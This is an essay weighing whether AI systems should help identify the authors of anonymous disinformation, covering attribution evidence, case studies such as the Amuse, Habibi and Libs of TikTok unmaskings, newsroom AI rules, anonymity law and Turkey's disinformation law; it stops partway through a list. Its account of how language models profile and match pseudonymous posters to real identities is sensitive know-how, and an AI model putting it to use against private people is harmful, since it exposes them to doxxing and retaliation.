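# Should AI systems help attribute anonymous disinformation to its authors?

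## What it means to attribute disinformation to an author

Attributing disinformation means working out who is responsible for it. Journalists, academics, social media companies and governments have done this for years, largely by hand, and AI systems can now do parts of the work. Suppose that on the morning of an election, an account with an invented name falsely posts that a city's polling places have closed. Someone copies the posts into an AI model and asks who runs the account. That person could be a reporter or an election official, but could equally be a neighbour with a grudge or a police officer in a country that jails its critics. People disagree about whether the model should answer. The question is difficult partly because "who" can mean a cluster of accounts, a company, a government or a person with a home address.

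Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads knowing it to be false, or meaning to deceive. Misinformation lacks that intent. A voter who misreads a notice about a relocated polling place and warns friends that it has closed is spreading misinformation. The same message is disinformation if a campaign worker writes it to keep people from voting. Anyone who calls a post disinformation is therefore judging its author's intent, often before knowing who the author is, and has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the account kept posting the claim after officials corrected it. Much of the published method for attribution comes from the study of influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them, and so do not include one person lying from a single account.

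Kaye (2015), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, written for the UN Human Rights Council, defined anonymity as "the condition of avoiding identification". A pseudonymous account has a lasting made-up name that its owner has not publicly linked to a real identity. Kaye thought pseudonyms alone gave little protection, because governments or others with the right skills can follow the traces users leave, such as IP addresses (numbers that identify a device's connection to the internet). Deanonymization means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account or text to a real person.

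Doxxing is publishing a person's identity or private details without consent, whether or not the aim is to harm. The philosopher David Douglas (2016, *Doxing*) separates three forms. "Deanonymizing" doxing reveals who someone is, "targeting" doxing reveals details such as a home address that let others reach the person, and "delegitimizing" doxing reveals intimate facts that damage the person's credibility. Critics have applied the word to journalists who unmasked pseudonymous internet users, and Douglas points out that using it implies the journalists did wrong. This report uses the word without that implication. Doxxing also differs from deanonymizing, because an investigator who works out a name and tells only the platform hasn't published it. Someone can also be doxxed without ever having been anonymous, as when a person posts a columnist's home address.

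### The kinds of evidence

The most widely used scheme for sorting the evidence comes from Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, a report for two European centres that study propaganda and hybrid threats. They distinguish three kinds:

- Technical evidence consists of digital traces: IP addresses, the registration of web domains, and financial ties.
- Behavioural evidence concerns how accounts act, including when they post, what they copy and whom they amplify.
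- Contextual evidence covers the content and its political setting, down to the language of the posts and the question of who benefits.

The phone number used to register the polling-place account would be technical evidence. If twenty other accounts posted the same sentence within a minute, that would be behavioural evidence. If the account named only cities that favour one party, that would be contextual evidence.

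IP addresses, patterns of behaviour and judgments about who benefits can all mislead. A virtual private network, or VPN, routes a user's traffic through another computer, so an IP address may point to the wrong country. Real people repeat what a covert network has planted, and from outside they can look like part of it. Asking who benefits can point to the wrong government, since one government can make its operation look like another's.

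Investigators therefore look for several signs that point to the same source. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) examines the website of a Russian "Foundation for Combating Repression", the origin of a fabricated story about Ukrainian authorities forcibly deporting children to Spain. The site's registration listed only a "Private Person". It shared an IP address with about 1,700 other sites, and its security certificates came from a free provider that doesn't check identities. Many harmless websites fit that description, so these details became useful evidence only when combined with each other and with the foundation's known tie to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group.

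Pamment and Smith add a legal and ethical assessment of whether to publish an attribution at all. Investigators ask whether blame would be proportionate, whether they risk a libel suit or retaliation, and whose personal data they would expose. They may decide not to publish an attribution even when they are confident in it. Smith and colleagues give the example of an analyst who declines to name someone in the EU who spreads pro-Kremlin messages, because free-expression protections cover that person. The analyst might decide otherwise after finding direct links to a Russian company.

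An attribution should also come with a statement of confidence. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023), a working version of the same scheme, has three grades. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or too fragmentary to support solid deductions. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but lacks the quality or corroboration needed for high confidence. High confidence rests on high-quality information but "still carries a risk of being wrong". However, only ten of the 59 research reports on influence operations that Pamment and Smith reviewed expressed a confidence level, and most of the others that made an attribution presented it as fact.

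### How far an attribution can go

An investigator can stop at several points, and the evidence needed changes along the way. For the polling-place account the possible answers look like this:

| Level | A possible answer | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | The posts are false, and one writer probably produced them all | Official polling information; wording, dialect, recurring mistakes |
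| Linked accounts | Whoever runs this account also runs three others | Shared registration details, or a close match in style, timing and content |
| Network | Forty accounts and two websites are working together | Repeated coordination; common hosting or tracking codes |
| Organisation or state | A marketing firm runs the network for a client | Company registers, contracts, payments, platform or intelligence records |
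| Named person | The author is a particular individual | A verified connection between the account and a legal identity |

Naming, in what follows, means attribution at the last of these levels.

Linking a network to an organisation often depends on small technical overlaps. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, looked for substitute websites. According to Smith and colleagues, the analysts counted a site as part of RT's infrastructure only if it matched on at least two technical indicators, such as a shared IP address and a shared Google Analytics code. A shared Google Analytics code shows that two sites send their visitor data to the same account.

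Many investigations do not name the organisation responsible. *Attributing Endless Mayfly* describes 135 inauthentic articles, 72 web domains and 11 invented personas. It concludes with moderate confidence that the operation was "Iran-aligned", a phrase that does not identify an agency or an employee.

The wording of an attribution matters a good deal. "Actors based in country X" means only that the operation ran from that country. "Individuals associated with organisation Y" leaves open whether the organisation ordered it. Smith and colleagues also adapt security scholar Jason Healey's scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks. If officials merely repeat an operation's claims and the operation's aims fit state policy, the evidence may support "state-encouraged". An analyst would want something like a procurement contract or proof of technical support before calling it "state-coordinated",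 and "state-ordered" requires evidence of direct command.

An investigator also doesn't have to work through the levels in order. Our hypothetical author may have no network or employer, and may reveal their identity by reusing an old email address. In other cases, the evidence points strongly to a military agency while its individual officers remain unknown. Naming who ran an operation can also leave open the more important question of who commissioned it. In a database of platform takedowns that Pamment and Smith examined, public relations and marketing companies made up about 21 percent of attributed operations, the largest category, while governments made up 7 percent. The companies had probably worked for clients, but the platforms could not identify those clients from their technical data.

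### What outsiders cannot see

An open-source investigation uses only material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as posts, domain records, company registers and photographs. A platform can see much more of its own service: the email address and phone number behind an account, the IP addresses its owner logs in from, activity in private groups, and links to accounts it removed earlier. Intelligence agencies also use intercepted communications and informants. A judge can issue a warrant that compels a company to hand over its records, and an indictment may then make some of them public.

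This explains why most firm attributions to states start with a platform or a government. Platforms publish theirs in takedown reports, where they describe the accounts they removed and name who they hold responsible. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 research reports from 24 organisations, many of them well-known specialists. Nineteen reports contained their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, ten added evidence to someone else's, and four had none. Leaving aside openly state-run or pro-state media, where the source is no secret, attributions from open sources alone made up 10 percent of the total. In one case, the research company Graphika lacked the evidence to independently verify a platform's attribution to Russian military intelligence.

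Platforms usually publish their conclusions but withhold the data. Some of their reasons are respectable, such as protecting the privacy of ordinary users caught up in an operation, or not teaching its operators how to avoid detection. Pamment and Smith also suspect commercial motives. Platforms' own evidence is incomplete too, since they see little of what happens on other services and usually nothing of the money behind a campaign.

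When neither a platform nor a court has identified who is behind a set of accounts, outsiders may guess. Thomas (2024), in *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation*, describes at least 37 accounts on X that posted strikingly similar messages supporting the Australian senator Linda Reynolds in August 2024. Users speculated that Reynolds had paid for them, and news outlets suggested that a foreign actor was responsible. Thomas, an open-source investigator, found no evidence for either theory. The accounts commented on current news in several countries, and Thomas thought it quite possible that their operators simply meant to sell them to people who wanted fake followers.

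Which data is open and which only platforms hold also changes over time. In November 2025 X began to show the country where an account is based, the date it joined and its changes of username. Human Rights Watch noted in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) that the company had not previously disclosed these details. According to Indicator, a publication for online investigators, the feature also shows how an account connects to X, for instance through a particular country's app store. These details are useful leads, though Axios (2025) reported that X conceded its data on the country of registration was "not 100% for old accounts". But in 2024 and 2025 platforms restricted the interfaces that outside researchers use to collect posts in bulk.

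### Practical obscurity

Even without platform data, a pseudonymous author's public traces may be enough to identify them. Most people are protected because nobody takes the trouble to find and connect those traces, which lawyers call practical obscurity.

The phrase comes from a dispute over criminal records. Journalists had asked the FBI for the "rap sheet" (the compiled history of arrests and convictions) of a man named Charles Medico. They argued that releasing it would do little harm to his privacy because the events it listed were already public record. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and let the government withhold the file. It reasoned that compiling public facts can itself invade someone's privacy, because there is a "vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information".

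In *On the Right to Obscurity*, the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog defines obscurity more broadly, as the protection people have when their personal information is "difficult for some people to obtain or correctly interpret". Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) write in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that people have assumed that deanonymizing pseudonymous accounts, though possible in theory, takes too much effort for anyone to do it widely. For example, a user might mention a teaching job in one post, a flooded street in another, and a sister's wedding abroad two years later. No single post identifies her. A patient investigator might put them together in a few days, but would rarely have reason to spend that long on her. An AI system that can read and search with little effort makes such an investigation more practical.

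### The tasks an AI system can do

Lermen and colleagues break deanonymization into two steps, building a profile of the unknown person from their posts and then matching the profile to a known identity. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can help with both. People can also use the same abilities to find a known person's secret account, or to connect two pseudonymous accounts without learning a real name.

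A model can summarise the posts about polling places, pick out the false claims and note signs of dialect or translation. It can look for linked accounts by comparing posting times and applying stylometry, which infers who wrote a text from measurable habits of style. The trade-press column *Can AI Solve the Hacker Attribution Problem?* in Security Boulevard suggests that uneven style across messages may also help to tell an organisation from an individual. A model can also group accounts in a suspected network by repeated phrases and shared links. With web access, it can search company registers, domain records and archived pages for the organisation behind the accounts.

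At the last level, an AI model can propose a name. It collects candidates who fit the profile, checks each against the details in the posts, and either gives its best guess or names no one. Comparing style at this stage requires known writing by the right person, so an author who has published nothing under their own name is harder to find this way. AI can already identify some authors, but unless a platform runs the model on its own records, the model works from the same open sources as any outsider, without data on who logged in or from where.

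People take three main positions on how a model should respond to such a request. Some hold that AI systems should help attribute disinformation all the way to the author's real name when the evidence supports it. Others hold that AI systems should refuse to connect any anonymous or pseudonymous author to a real person, whoever is asking. A third group holds that the systems should help expose networks, organisations and states, but help name individuals only under strict conditions.

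## The case for AI help in naming authors

People who want AI systems to help name those who write anonymous disinformation argue mainly that writers should be accountable for their lies. Someone who lies under an invented name is at much less risk of losing a job or a libel suit than someone who uses their own, and can open another account if a platform closes the first. Journalists have long made this case in defence of their own reporting. After a fellow reporter named an anonymous Twitter user in 2022, Christopher Mathias tweeted that "you don't have a right to spread hate/fear/lies anonymously". His tweet appears in CFWIJ's *United States*, a statement from a group that supports women journalists.

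### From accountability to AI

End Wokeness, an anonymous US-based X account, is an example of what these journalists object to. British MPs cited its disinformation about the attacker in the 2024 Southport stabbings as a key contributor to the riots that followed. According to Hyphen's *Overseas X accounts that fuelled 2024 riots still targeting UK Muslims* (2025), the account appeared to have faced no penalty, and almost a year later it started a hate campaign against Rotherham's first female Muslim mayor.

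Real names don't restrain everyone. Lopes Buarque (2025) found in *How 'verified accounts' on X fuelled far-right riots in the UK* that accounts with X's blue checkmark played a pivotal role in inciting the same riots, and that the account of X's owner, Elon Musk, acted as a booster. But everyone who read Musk's posts knew they were his and could take his interests into account.

Readers of an anonymous account can't see who runs it. A Facebook page named Britain Today had 192,000 followers and posted memes calling for the deportation of all Muslims from the UK. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), a British newsroom, traced it to a Pakistani creator. A spokesperson for London's mayor called the case evidence of an "outrage economy" in which people profit from poisonous stories. Followers who thought the page was run by angry British people would surely want to know this. In this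 case, though, they mostly need to know the creator's nationality and motive, and a legal name would add little.

Supporters can also argue that exposing a few authors would do much to limit disinformation, because a small number of accounts have most of the influence. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, studied 47 Russian-linked accounts that tried to sway public debate after four terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017. Eight of them posted at least 475 messages, which other users reposted more than 153,000 times, or about 320 times per message.

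Investigators rarely have the staff to keep up with disinformation campaigns. Jones and Dsouza (2026) spent three years investigating a covert advertising campaign against Muslims, migrants and Qatar, which they describe in *Manufacturing the “Great Replacement”*. In a thread about the findings, Jones (2026) counted 72 named campaigns and 533 million recorded exposures across 30 countries. Meta removed the first network in May 2024, but the advertising came back under new names that November. By the time the researchers published, the campaign had been running for 37 months.

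The case for AI help extends the argument that journalists made in defense of reporters who name authors. If exposing an influential deceiver serves the public, and lack of time keeps reporters from doing it more often, then a tool that finds the same records faster serves the public too. If a reporter was going to name an author anyway, a model's refusal to help would only delay the naming while the author kept posting.

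### The Amuse account

Supporters have a strong example in an investigation by the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Czopek (2025) set out to learn who ran Amuse, an X account with a Star Wars stormtrooper as its profile picture and more than 603,000 followers. Its followers included the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt. Elon Musk, then an adviser to President Trump, had 218 million followers. He reposted Amuse at least twice on 11 February 2025, once about two hours before he appeared beside Trump in the Oval Office, and replied to its posts more than 25 times in the weeks that followed.

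Several of the posts that Musk amplified were false. One claimed that the "open border" was a deliberate plan to move Democratic voters into Republican states, another that Michigan had more registered voters than eligible citizens, and a third that a *60 Minutes* clip showed Kamala Harris lying. Amuse also published graphics that looked like news stories but carried disclaimers in tiny type, such as "accuracy confidence: low". The disclaimers suggest that the owner knew some of the material was doubtful. Czopek called the claims falsehoods but did not try to prove that the owner meant to deceive.

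The evidence for the owner's identity came from pages that anyone could open:

- Older artwork on Amuse's Substack newsletter, and the description of its oldest YouTube video, carried another name, "Politique Republic".
- That name also had ties to Toyotomi Yukimura, a supposed Japanese "parody artist". A man named Alexander Muse held an NFT (a digital collectible) that Yukimura had designed as a "provisional patent".
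- Muse listed the NFT under "patents" on his LinkedIn profile, where he also described Politique Republic as his book publisher.
- Muse's blog on Medium, which he had not updated since 2020, invited readers to connect with him on X and linked to the Amuse account.
- The Media Research Center, a conservative group, had reported that Twitter suspended "Muse, tweeting as @amuse" in March 2021.

The account's description of its owner, a "serial entrepreneur" in his fifties who had raised venture capital, also fits Muse, a 53-year-old business consultant in Dallas. The blog is probably the strongest evidence, because Muse had tied his own name to the account there. He had lost most of his anonymity before PolitiFact started looking, and practical obscurity protected the rest.

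Czopek tried to reach the owner through X, email, Signal, text message and Substack, and got no answer. According to the account's profile, the owner moved house and made the account anonymous after his tweets drew the attention of activists in 2020 and someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his front door. Czopek found no news reports of such an attack in Texas between May and August 2020, and the Dallas police said they couldn't provide information without more details. The story remains unconfirmed, but it hasn't been disproved.

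PolitiFact said in the article that it published the name because the account was prominent in online conversations between powerful people in American politics. It did not add a separate editors' note. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, made the same point to Czopek about Catturd, another anonymous account that Trump and Musk have shared: "Nothing that goes by the name catturd2 should have any influence over political discourse."

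Readers learned that Amuse was at least partly a business. It sold subscriptions at $4 a month on X and $50 a year on Substack. It could also earn a share of X's revenue, though Czopek could not work out how much it made. She found no sign that Muse was a major political donor and reported no hidden sponsor.

This took a lot of work. Czopek's list of sources has more than a hundred entries, including archived blog posts, campaign-donation records, the US patent office and three academics who teach Japanese or Asian languages. A model with web access could probably have found the main links in minutes, leaving her more time to check them.

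### The Habibi investigation

The British outlet Byline Times spent six months investigating @habibi_uk, an anonymous X account that accused public figures of antisemitism and of supporting extremism. In *'Habibi'*, the first part of the investigation, Evans (2026) wrote that the outlet pursued the story because anonymous accounts often make online pile-ons worse and "can act with legal impunity". The article opened with the case of Misan Harriman, a photographer who chaired London's Southbank Centre. In May 2026 British media ran 38 articles about him in 18 days, which Evans described as a sustained cancellation campaign.

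Four days later Evans (2026), in *Who Is Habibi?*, named Benjamin Tait, a 61-year-old former US Foreign Service officer, as the person behind the account. Evans also concluded, from an analysis of almost 300,000 posts, that Habibi was central to a network of 13 anonymous accounts. *Who is behind Habibi UK, an X account that targeted critics* (2026), an Al Jazeera report republished by Grenada Chronicle, describes the records more fully. Company records list Tait as sole director and controlling owner of the firm behind Mainstream, a campaign that spent £134,457 during the 2019 general election. Election returns show that the campaign paid him £6,880 for overheads and administration, and list no donor.

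Those records document Tait's political work but don't by themselves connect him to the account. However, two of the investigation's harshest critics, the antisemitism researcher Dave Rich and the online magazine *spiked*, accept that Byline identified the right man.

Byline did not find out who, if anyone, paid for Habibi's work. Evans still described the other accounts as an "anonymous network", and Mainstream's donors remained unknown. The critics saw no sign of a paymaster. spiked's *The mad, hate-filled world of Byline Times* (2026), by a writer whom Byline had listed among the account's amplifiers, argues that one man posting his own opinions under a pseudonym is blogging, and that calling it an "influence operation" is absurd. Rich (2026), in *Byline Times’ waste of time*, notes that Byline had no evidence of anyone directing anyone else. If the accounts were just people who agreed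 with and reposted each other, the critics are right to reject the label.

Rich's more serious objection was that Byline had not shown a single untrue post by Habibi. He quoted its statement that it took no position on whether the account's criticisms were "either accurate or legitimate". Later that day Byline published its evidence in Ahmed (2026), *‘Habibi’ Disinformation Account Targeted 153 Labour MPs, Including the Prime Minister*, which reported misleading or unsupported claims about 101 of the 153 MPs. According to Ahmed, Habibi had altered quotations, set MPs beside footage from other events, and falsely presented their signatures on letters as support for terrorism. If that holds up, it answers much of Rich's complaint. But Byline had called the account's campaigns disinformation eight days before it published this evidence, and had named Tait four days before. A newsroom that names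 someone for spreading disinformation ought to publish its proof of falsehood first, or at least at the same time.

The best argument for the naming came later still, when Evans and Ahmed (2026), in *Government Reports on Extremism Used Anonymous and Opaquely Funded ‘Habibi’ X Account*, found that four government-commissioned reports had used Habibi's work as evidence. One was Sir William Shawcross's review of Prevent, the British government's programme against radicalisation. Ministers and officials reading those reports had good reason to want to know that one of the sources was a man who had run an election campaign company.

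But Byline's phrase "legal impunity" is too strong. David Miller, a professor who had brought a legal claim, obtained a High Court order in March 2021 requiring Twitter to hand over information about the account. The operator's name stayed out of the public record, but someone with a legal grievance had a way to pursue it. Jewish Voice for Liberation's *Prolific Zionist troll unmasked* (2026) credits Miller with helping to identify Tait.

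The investigation also went further into Tait's life than its purpose required. Byline told readers there was no evidence he had Jewish ancestry, a detail that both Rich and *spiked* found objectionable and that has no bearing on whether his posts were true. A model that builds a profile from everything it can find would find a person's ancestry as easily as company records, and someone would have to decide to leave it out. The account stopped posting after the first part appeared, but one case is weak evidence that naming reduces disinformation in general.

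### The Libs of TikTok dispute

In 2022 Mathias was defending a colleague, Taylor Lorenz of the *Washington Post*, who that April had named Chaya Raichik as the person behind Libs of TikTok. The Twitter account reposted videos, mostly by LGBTQ+ people, and often framed them in ways that Lorenz described as designed to generate outrage. It had more than 674,000 followers, and schools had reportedly fired several teachers after it featured them, according to The Week's *Conservatives complain of 'doxxing' after exposé reveals woman behind 'Libs of TikTok'*. Salon's *On Twitter, "Libs of TikTok" stokes culture wars outrage* (2022) adds that the *Post* reported Libs of TikTok was influencing state legislation. The press secretary to Florida's governor credited it with "opening her eyes" to alleged indoctrination in schools.

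Conservatives accused Lorenz of doxxing. The Spectator's *Washington Post lies in defense of Taylor Lorenz* argued that Raichik was otherwise a private citizen, objected that Lorenz had gone to the home of Raichik's relatives, and withheld Raichik's name. Others pointed out that Lorenz had recently spoken about how online harassment had harmed her. Naming Raichik also affected a woman with the same name, who told The Daily Wire that she and her family had received threats.

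Cameron Barr, the *Post*'s senior managing editor, replied that Lorenz's methods "comport entirely" with the paper's professional standards, and that Raichik had had a significant impact through the account and her media interviews. Lorenz defended the house visit as ordinary reporting, and wrote that she had used "every tool I had, to ensure I had the correct woman". The Washington Times (2022) quoted the communication scholar Kara Alaimo calling the article "accountability" rather than "doxing". Raichik's name was also poorly hidden. Tamkin (2022), in *Who has the right to be anonymous?*, wrote that Lorenz had "confirmed" the name, since Raichik appeared to have registered the domain libsoftiktok.us under it.

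Part of this quarrel is over what counts as doxxing. The Week defines it as revealing an identity with malicious intent. By that definition, a reporter with a public-interest reason hasn't doxxed anyone. If motive doesn't matter, the *Post* did doxx Raichik, and the disagreement is over whether doing so was justified.

The *Post* had a good case for naming Raichik as the owner of Libs of TikTok because the account was influential, and a weaker case based on deception. Much of what the account posted was real video of real people. Framing can mislead, but the paper publicly defended its decision by citing the account's impact, which did not require showing that Raichik had lied. Someone who asks an AI model to name the owner of such an account is asking for help against an influential political opponent, who may or may not be spreading disinformation.

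### What investigative newsrooms let AI do

Investigative newsrooms have begun to write rules for AI, which generally allow its use in the early stages of an inquiry. The Outlaw Ocean Project, a newsroom that reports on crime and abuse at sea, follows the position that the American newsroom ProPublica published in March 2025. Its *OO Approach to AI Practices and Values* states that AI can help reporters analyse large amounts of data, identify patterns and generate leads, but should "not replicate the very time-intensive work" that journalists do. Under this policy, AI could sort 300,000 posts to find accounts that repeat each other, but a reporter would still have to knock on a door to check that the right person lives there.

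This weakens but doesn't defeat the argument based on lack of staff. The slowest part of naming someone is often the checking, which these newsrooms want people to do. A model may shorten the search from weeks to hours, but the reporter will still need days or weeks to confirm the result and seek a reply.

There are practical reasons for keeping a person in charge. Online Journalism Blog lists accuracy, bias and explainability among the main difficulties with using AI in investigations. Explainability matters a great deal when naming someone. PolitiFact could show readers each link between Amuse and Muse. A reporter whose only evidence is that a model found two writing styles similar would struggle to justify the name to an editor, and even more so to a court.

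Reporters who check everything by hand still have to correct their work. Science Feedback's *Slay News’ Frank Bergman isn’t a real person* found that a misinformation site claiming to be American was registered in the United Kingdom. The fact-checkers wrote only that the site had "associations" with a web designer, but they had to update even that sentence after publication when they received new information.

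The open-source investigation group Bellingcat limits how its investigators handle personal data, whatever tool they use to collect it. Under its *Principles for Data Collection* (2020), investigators should not publish images to "scandalise private individuals", and should share datasets with other organisations only for a purpose that fits the group's goals. For example, Bellingcat shared a collection of videos of violence against journalists at Black Lives Matter protests with lawyers who were challenging British exports of riot equipment to the United States. Partners who build a dataset with Bellingcat must first agree how they will use it.

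The rule predates modern chatbots and is awkward to apply to them. An investigator who pastes a file on a suspected author into a commercial model is handing it to an outside company, and the people in that file may include bystanders. *Policy considerations of open-source intelligence*, a study of Bellingcat's investigations, notes a concern in the literature that groups like Bellingcat sometimes put people's safety at risk by using their posts in ways those people had no idea about.

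### Whom the argument covers

The accountability argument supports naming people who deceive a large audience much more than it supports naming everyone who posts something false. Linvill told Czopek that about 75 percent of politically active users on X are anonymous. Sarah Jackson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Czopek that research suggests most anonymous accounts exist for "protective or innocuous" reasons.

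Suppose a pseudonymous user with 40 followers repeats the false claim about closed polling places. Hardly anyone reads her posts, no newsroom would spend a week investigating her, and knowing who employs her wouldn't help anyone judge the claim. The only part of the argument that still applies is that she has avoided the embarrassment of being wrong under her own name, which is true of nearly everyone who uses a pseudonym.

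It's also much easier to show influence than deception. Follower counts are public, and a fact-checker can often establish that a post is false. But PolitiFact didn't prove that Muse knew his claims were false, and the *Post* didn't base its defence on any lie by Raichik. Supporters can reply that anyone who reaches hundreds of thousands of people should be held accountable for repeated falsehoods, whether or not they meant to deceive. I see no contradiction in that view, but it would also justify naming an influential user who is sincerely mistaken.

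Until now, the time an investigation takes has helped limit which accounts get investigated. Byline Times had to decide that one account was worth six months of work. If a model cut that to an afternoon, a newsroom could pursue much smaller accounts, and so could a reader acting on a personal grudge. Supporters of using AI for this work therefore need another way to decide which accounts are important enough to investigate.

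Audience size alone would be a poor test. The account that announced on election morning that polling places had closed might have had only a few dozen followers then, but its posts could still have kept people from voting. Those voters would need a correction before the polls closed far more than the author's name. The name would matter in the following weeks to prosecutors and to reporters asking whether a campaign was involved, and by then there would be time to check it.

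## The case for refusing to name anyone

People who want AI systems to refuse these requests are mostly worried about the other people who write under made-up names. A model that followed their rule could still tell an election official that posts about closed polling places were false, draft a correction, and explain how to report the account to the platform, but it wouldn't name the account's owner. Most of the arguments for this view come from free-speech lawyers, press-freedom groups and privacy researchers. Few of them had chatbots in mind, and many would allow exceptions that a strict refusal rule would not.

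### Anonymous speech in law

American courts have protected anonymous political writing for more than sixty years. In *Talley v. California* (1960) the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that banned handbills unless they carried the names and addresses of the people behind them. Talley's leaflets called for a boycott of shops whose suppliers refused to hire Black, Mexican and Asian workers, and someone handing them out might understandably have preferred to leave off a home address.

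The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax at a public meeting in Ohio. She put her name on some of them but, according to Justia's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n*, attributed others she had written to concerned parents and taxpayers. A school official complained, and the state elections commission fined her $100. The Court threw out the fine and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

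Anonymity can also help readers. Post and Nunziato point out in *Anonymous Political Speech* that readers who don't know who is speaking have to judge the speech on its merits, which gives unpopular speakers a hearing they might not otherwise get. People could decide whether the school tax was worth paying, for example, without knowing who wrote the leaflet.

*McIntyre* gives much less protection to someone who lies. The Court objected to the breadth of the Ohio law, which covered leaflets that weren't even arguably false, individuals acting alone as well as organised campaigns, and leaflets handed out months before a vote as well as on its eve. The Court also noted that Ohio "may, and does, punish fraud directly", through separate bans on false campaign statements. A post falsely announcing on election morning that polling places have closed differs from McIntyre's leaflets in both truth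 and timing, so the ruling gives little protection to the person who posted it.

The justices also disagreed about the history. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result because he believed the First Amendment, as originally understood, protected anonymous political leaflets. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, pointing out that every state except California had some law of this kind to protect elections. People who favour naming can fairly say that a great many elected legislators thought voters should know who was behind campaign literature.

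A bigger problem for the refusal side is that both cases limit only what a government can do. A neighbour who recognised McIntyre's prose was free to tell others. The cases give good reasons to value anonymity, but they don't oblige a newspaper or an AI company to protect it.

In his 2015 report as UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, Kaye argued more broadly that people need privacy to form opinions as well as to voice them. For some, including activists and people persecuted for their sexuality, he argued that anonymity may be the only safe way to do either. He recounts that negotiators of the main UN treaty on civil and political rights rejected a proposal to add the words "anonymity is not permitted", partly because an author might need the protection. Countries still differ on this. Brazil's constitution prohibits anonymous speech, while South Korea's Constitutional Court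 struck down laws against it in 2012.

Kaye acknowledged that harassers can use anonymity as "a cowardly mask for discrimination", and he would let a state restrict it in a particular case if a court approved and the restriction was lawful, necessary and proportionate. A model that never names anyone allows no such exception. But a court can demand a platform's records, hear from the account's owner and control what happens to the name afterwards, and a chatbot can do none of this. Supporters of refusal can therefore argue that it leaves the decision to judges, as Kaye wanted.

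The accountability side answers that Kaye was writing about limits on states, and that reporters have never needed a judge's permission to name someone. I think this is right but incomplete. PolitiFact had no legal claim against the owner of Amuse, and if only courts could unmask people, its readers would probably never have learned who ran the account.

### What people do when they fear exposure

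Kaye wrote that fear of disclosure "likely deters" people from looking for information online, but he offered no measurements. Other researchers have tried to measure the effect, mostly after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the revelations and found that views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent. Reading an encyclopedia entry about a car bomb is legal, so many of the people who stayed away probably had nothing to hide.

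PEN America, a writers' organisation, surveyed more than 500 American writers later in 2013. Sixteen percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance, and 28 percent had cut back on or avoided social media. This evidence is closer to the question of anonymous authorship, but the survey relied on self-reports, and worried writers may have been more likely to answer.

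Both studies concern people who feared a spy agency. Someone posting about a bad employer is more likely to fear the employer, and it's hard to know whether that fear would deter them more or less.

Kang, Brown and Kiesler (2013), in *Why Do People Seek Anonymity on the Internet?*, interviewed 44 people from America, Asia, Europe and Africa who had sought anonymity online. Their reasons varied widely. About half had used it for something illegal, malicious or socially frowned upon, from hacking to looking at pornography. The sample is far too small to estimate how common each reason is, but the interviews suggest that the same person can have both good and bad reasons for hiding.

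Fear of exposure may deter honest critics more than liars, which is a problem for supporters who defend naming as a way to deter lies. A teacher who criticises her school under a pseudonym could lose her job if someone names her. The Pakistani creator of the Britain Today page had much less to fear from British readers learning his name. None of these studies compared the effect on liars with the effect on honest critics, though that comparison matters more here than the size of the overall effect.

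### Who decides what counts as disinformation

If AI models help name people who spread disinformation, someone has to decide what counts as disinformation. Many governments already have laws against it, and some use them against their critics.

Turkey's parliament made "publicly spreading misleading information" a crime in October 2022. Lawmakers were given assurances that the law would not be used against journalists, according to Bianet's *Disinformation law used against 83 journalists since 2022*. *Turkey* (2026), a joint statement by the International Press Institute and more than twenty other groups, reports that at least 83 journalists have since faced charges 114 times. That total includes more than formal charges. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s disinformation law used to charge at least 83 journalists since 2022* lists 54 investigations, 39 court cases, 11 detentions and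 10 arrests, which add up to 114, so one story may be counted several times.

In November 2026 a Turkish court sentenced the reporter Fırat Fıstık to 15 months in prison for a story about the defence ministry buying coolant for its F-4 jets from Elbit Systems, an Israeli company. Medyascope (2026), the outlet he works for, reports that the ministry had announced the purchase on its own website. The prosecutor still called the story far from the truth and an attempt to shape public perception. Fıstık won't go to prison for now, because the court deferred the judgment and will drop the case if he commits no new intentional offence within five years.

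In April 2026 a Turkish court jailed the editor Mehmet Yetim before trial over a report containing an error he had already corrected, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Journalist Mehmet Yetim arrested in Turkey for ‘spreading disinformation’* (2026). An honest mistake that has been corrected is misinformation at most. Even Feti Yıldız, a senior politician who was among the first to sign the bill, has said he opposes most of the arrests of journalists over their reporting.

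Such a law can frighten people even when few are convicted. The Turkish legal group MLSA monitored 39 hearings for its paper *Publicly Spreading Misleading Information and Freedom of Expression*. More than 72 percent of the cases targeted journalists and other media workers, and no journalist whose case had concluded was convicted. MLSA attributed the deterrent effect to long trials and the risk of detention. Courts have since convicted some journalists. On a single day in April 2026, Istanbul courts sentenced three to terms of 15 to 30 months.

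Other governments use similar laws:

- In Myanmar the military has detained 227 journalists since its 2021 coup and charged 181, mainly with incitement, "false news" and counter-terrorism offences. ICNL's *Journalist Detentions in Myanmar* (2024), which the group updated in September 2026, counts 100 who received prison sentences.
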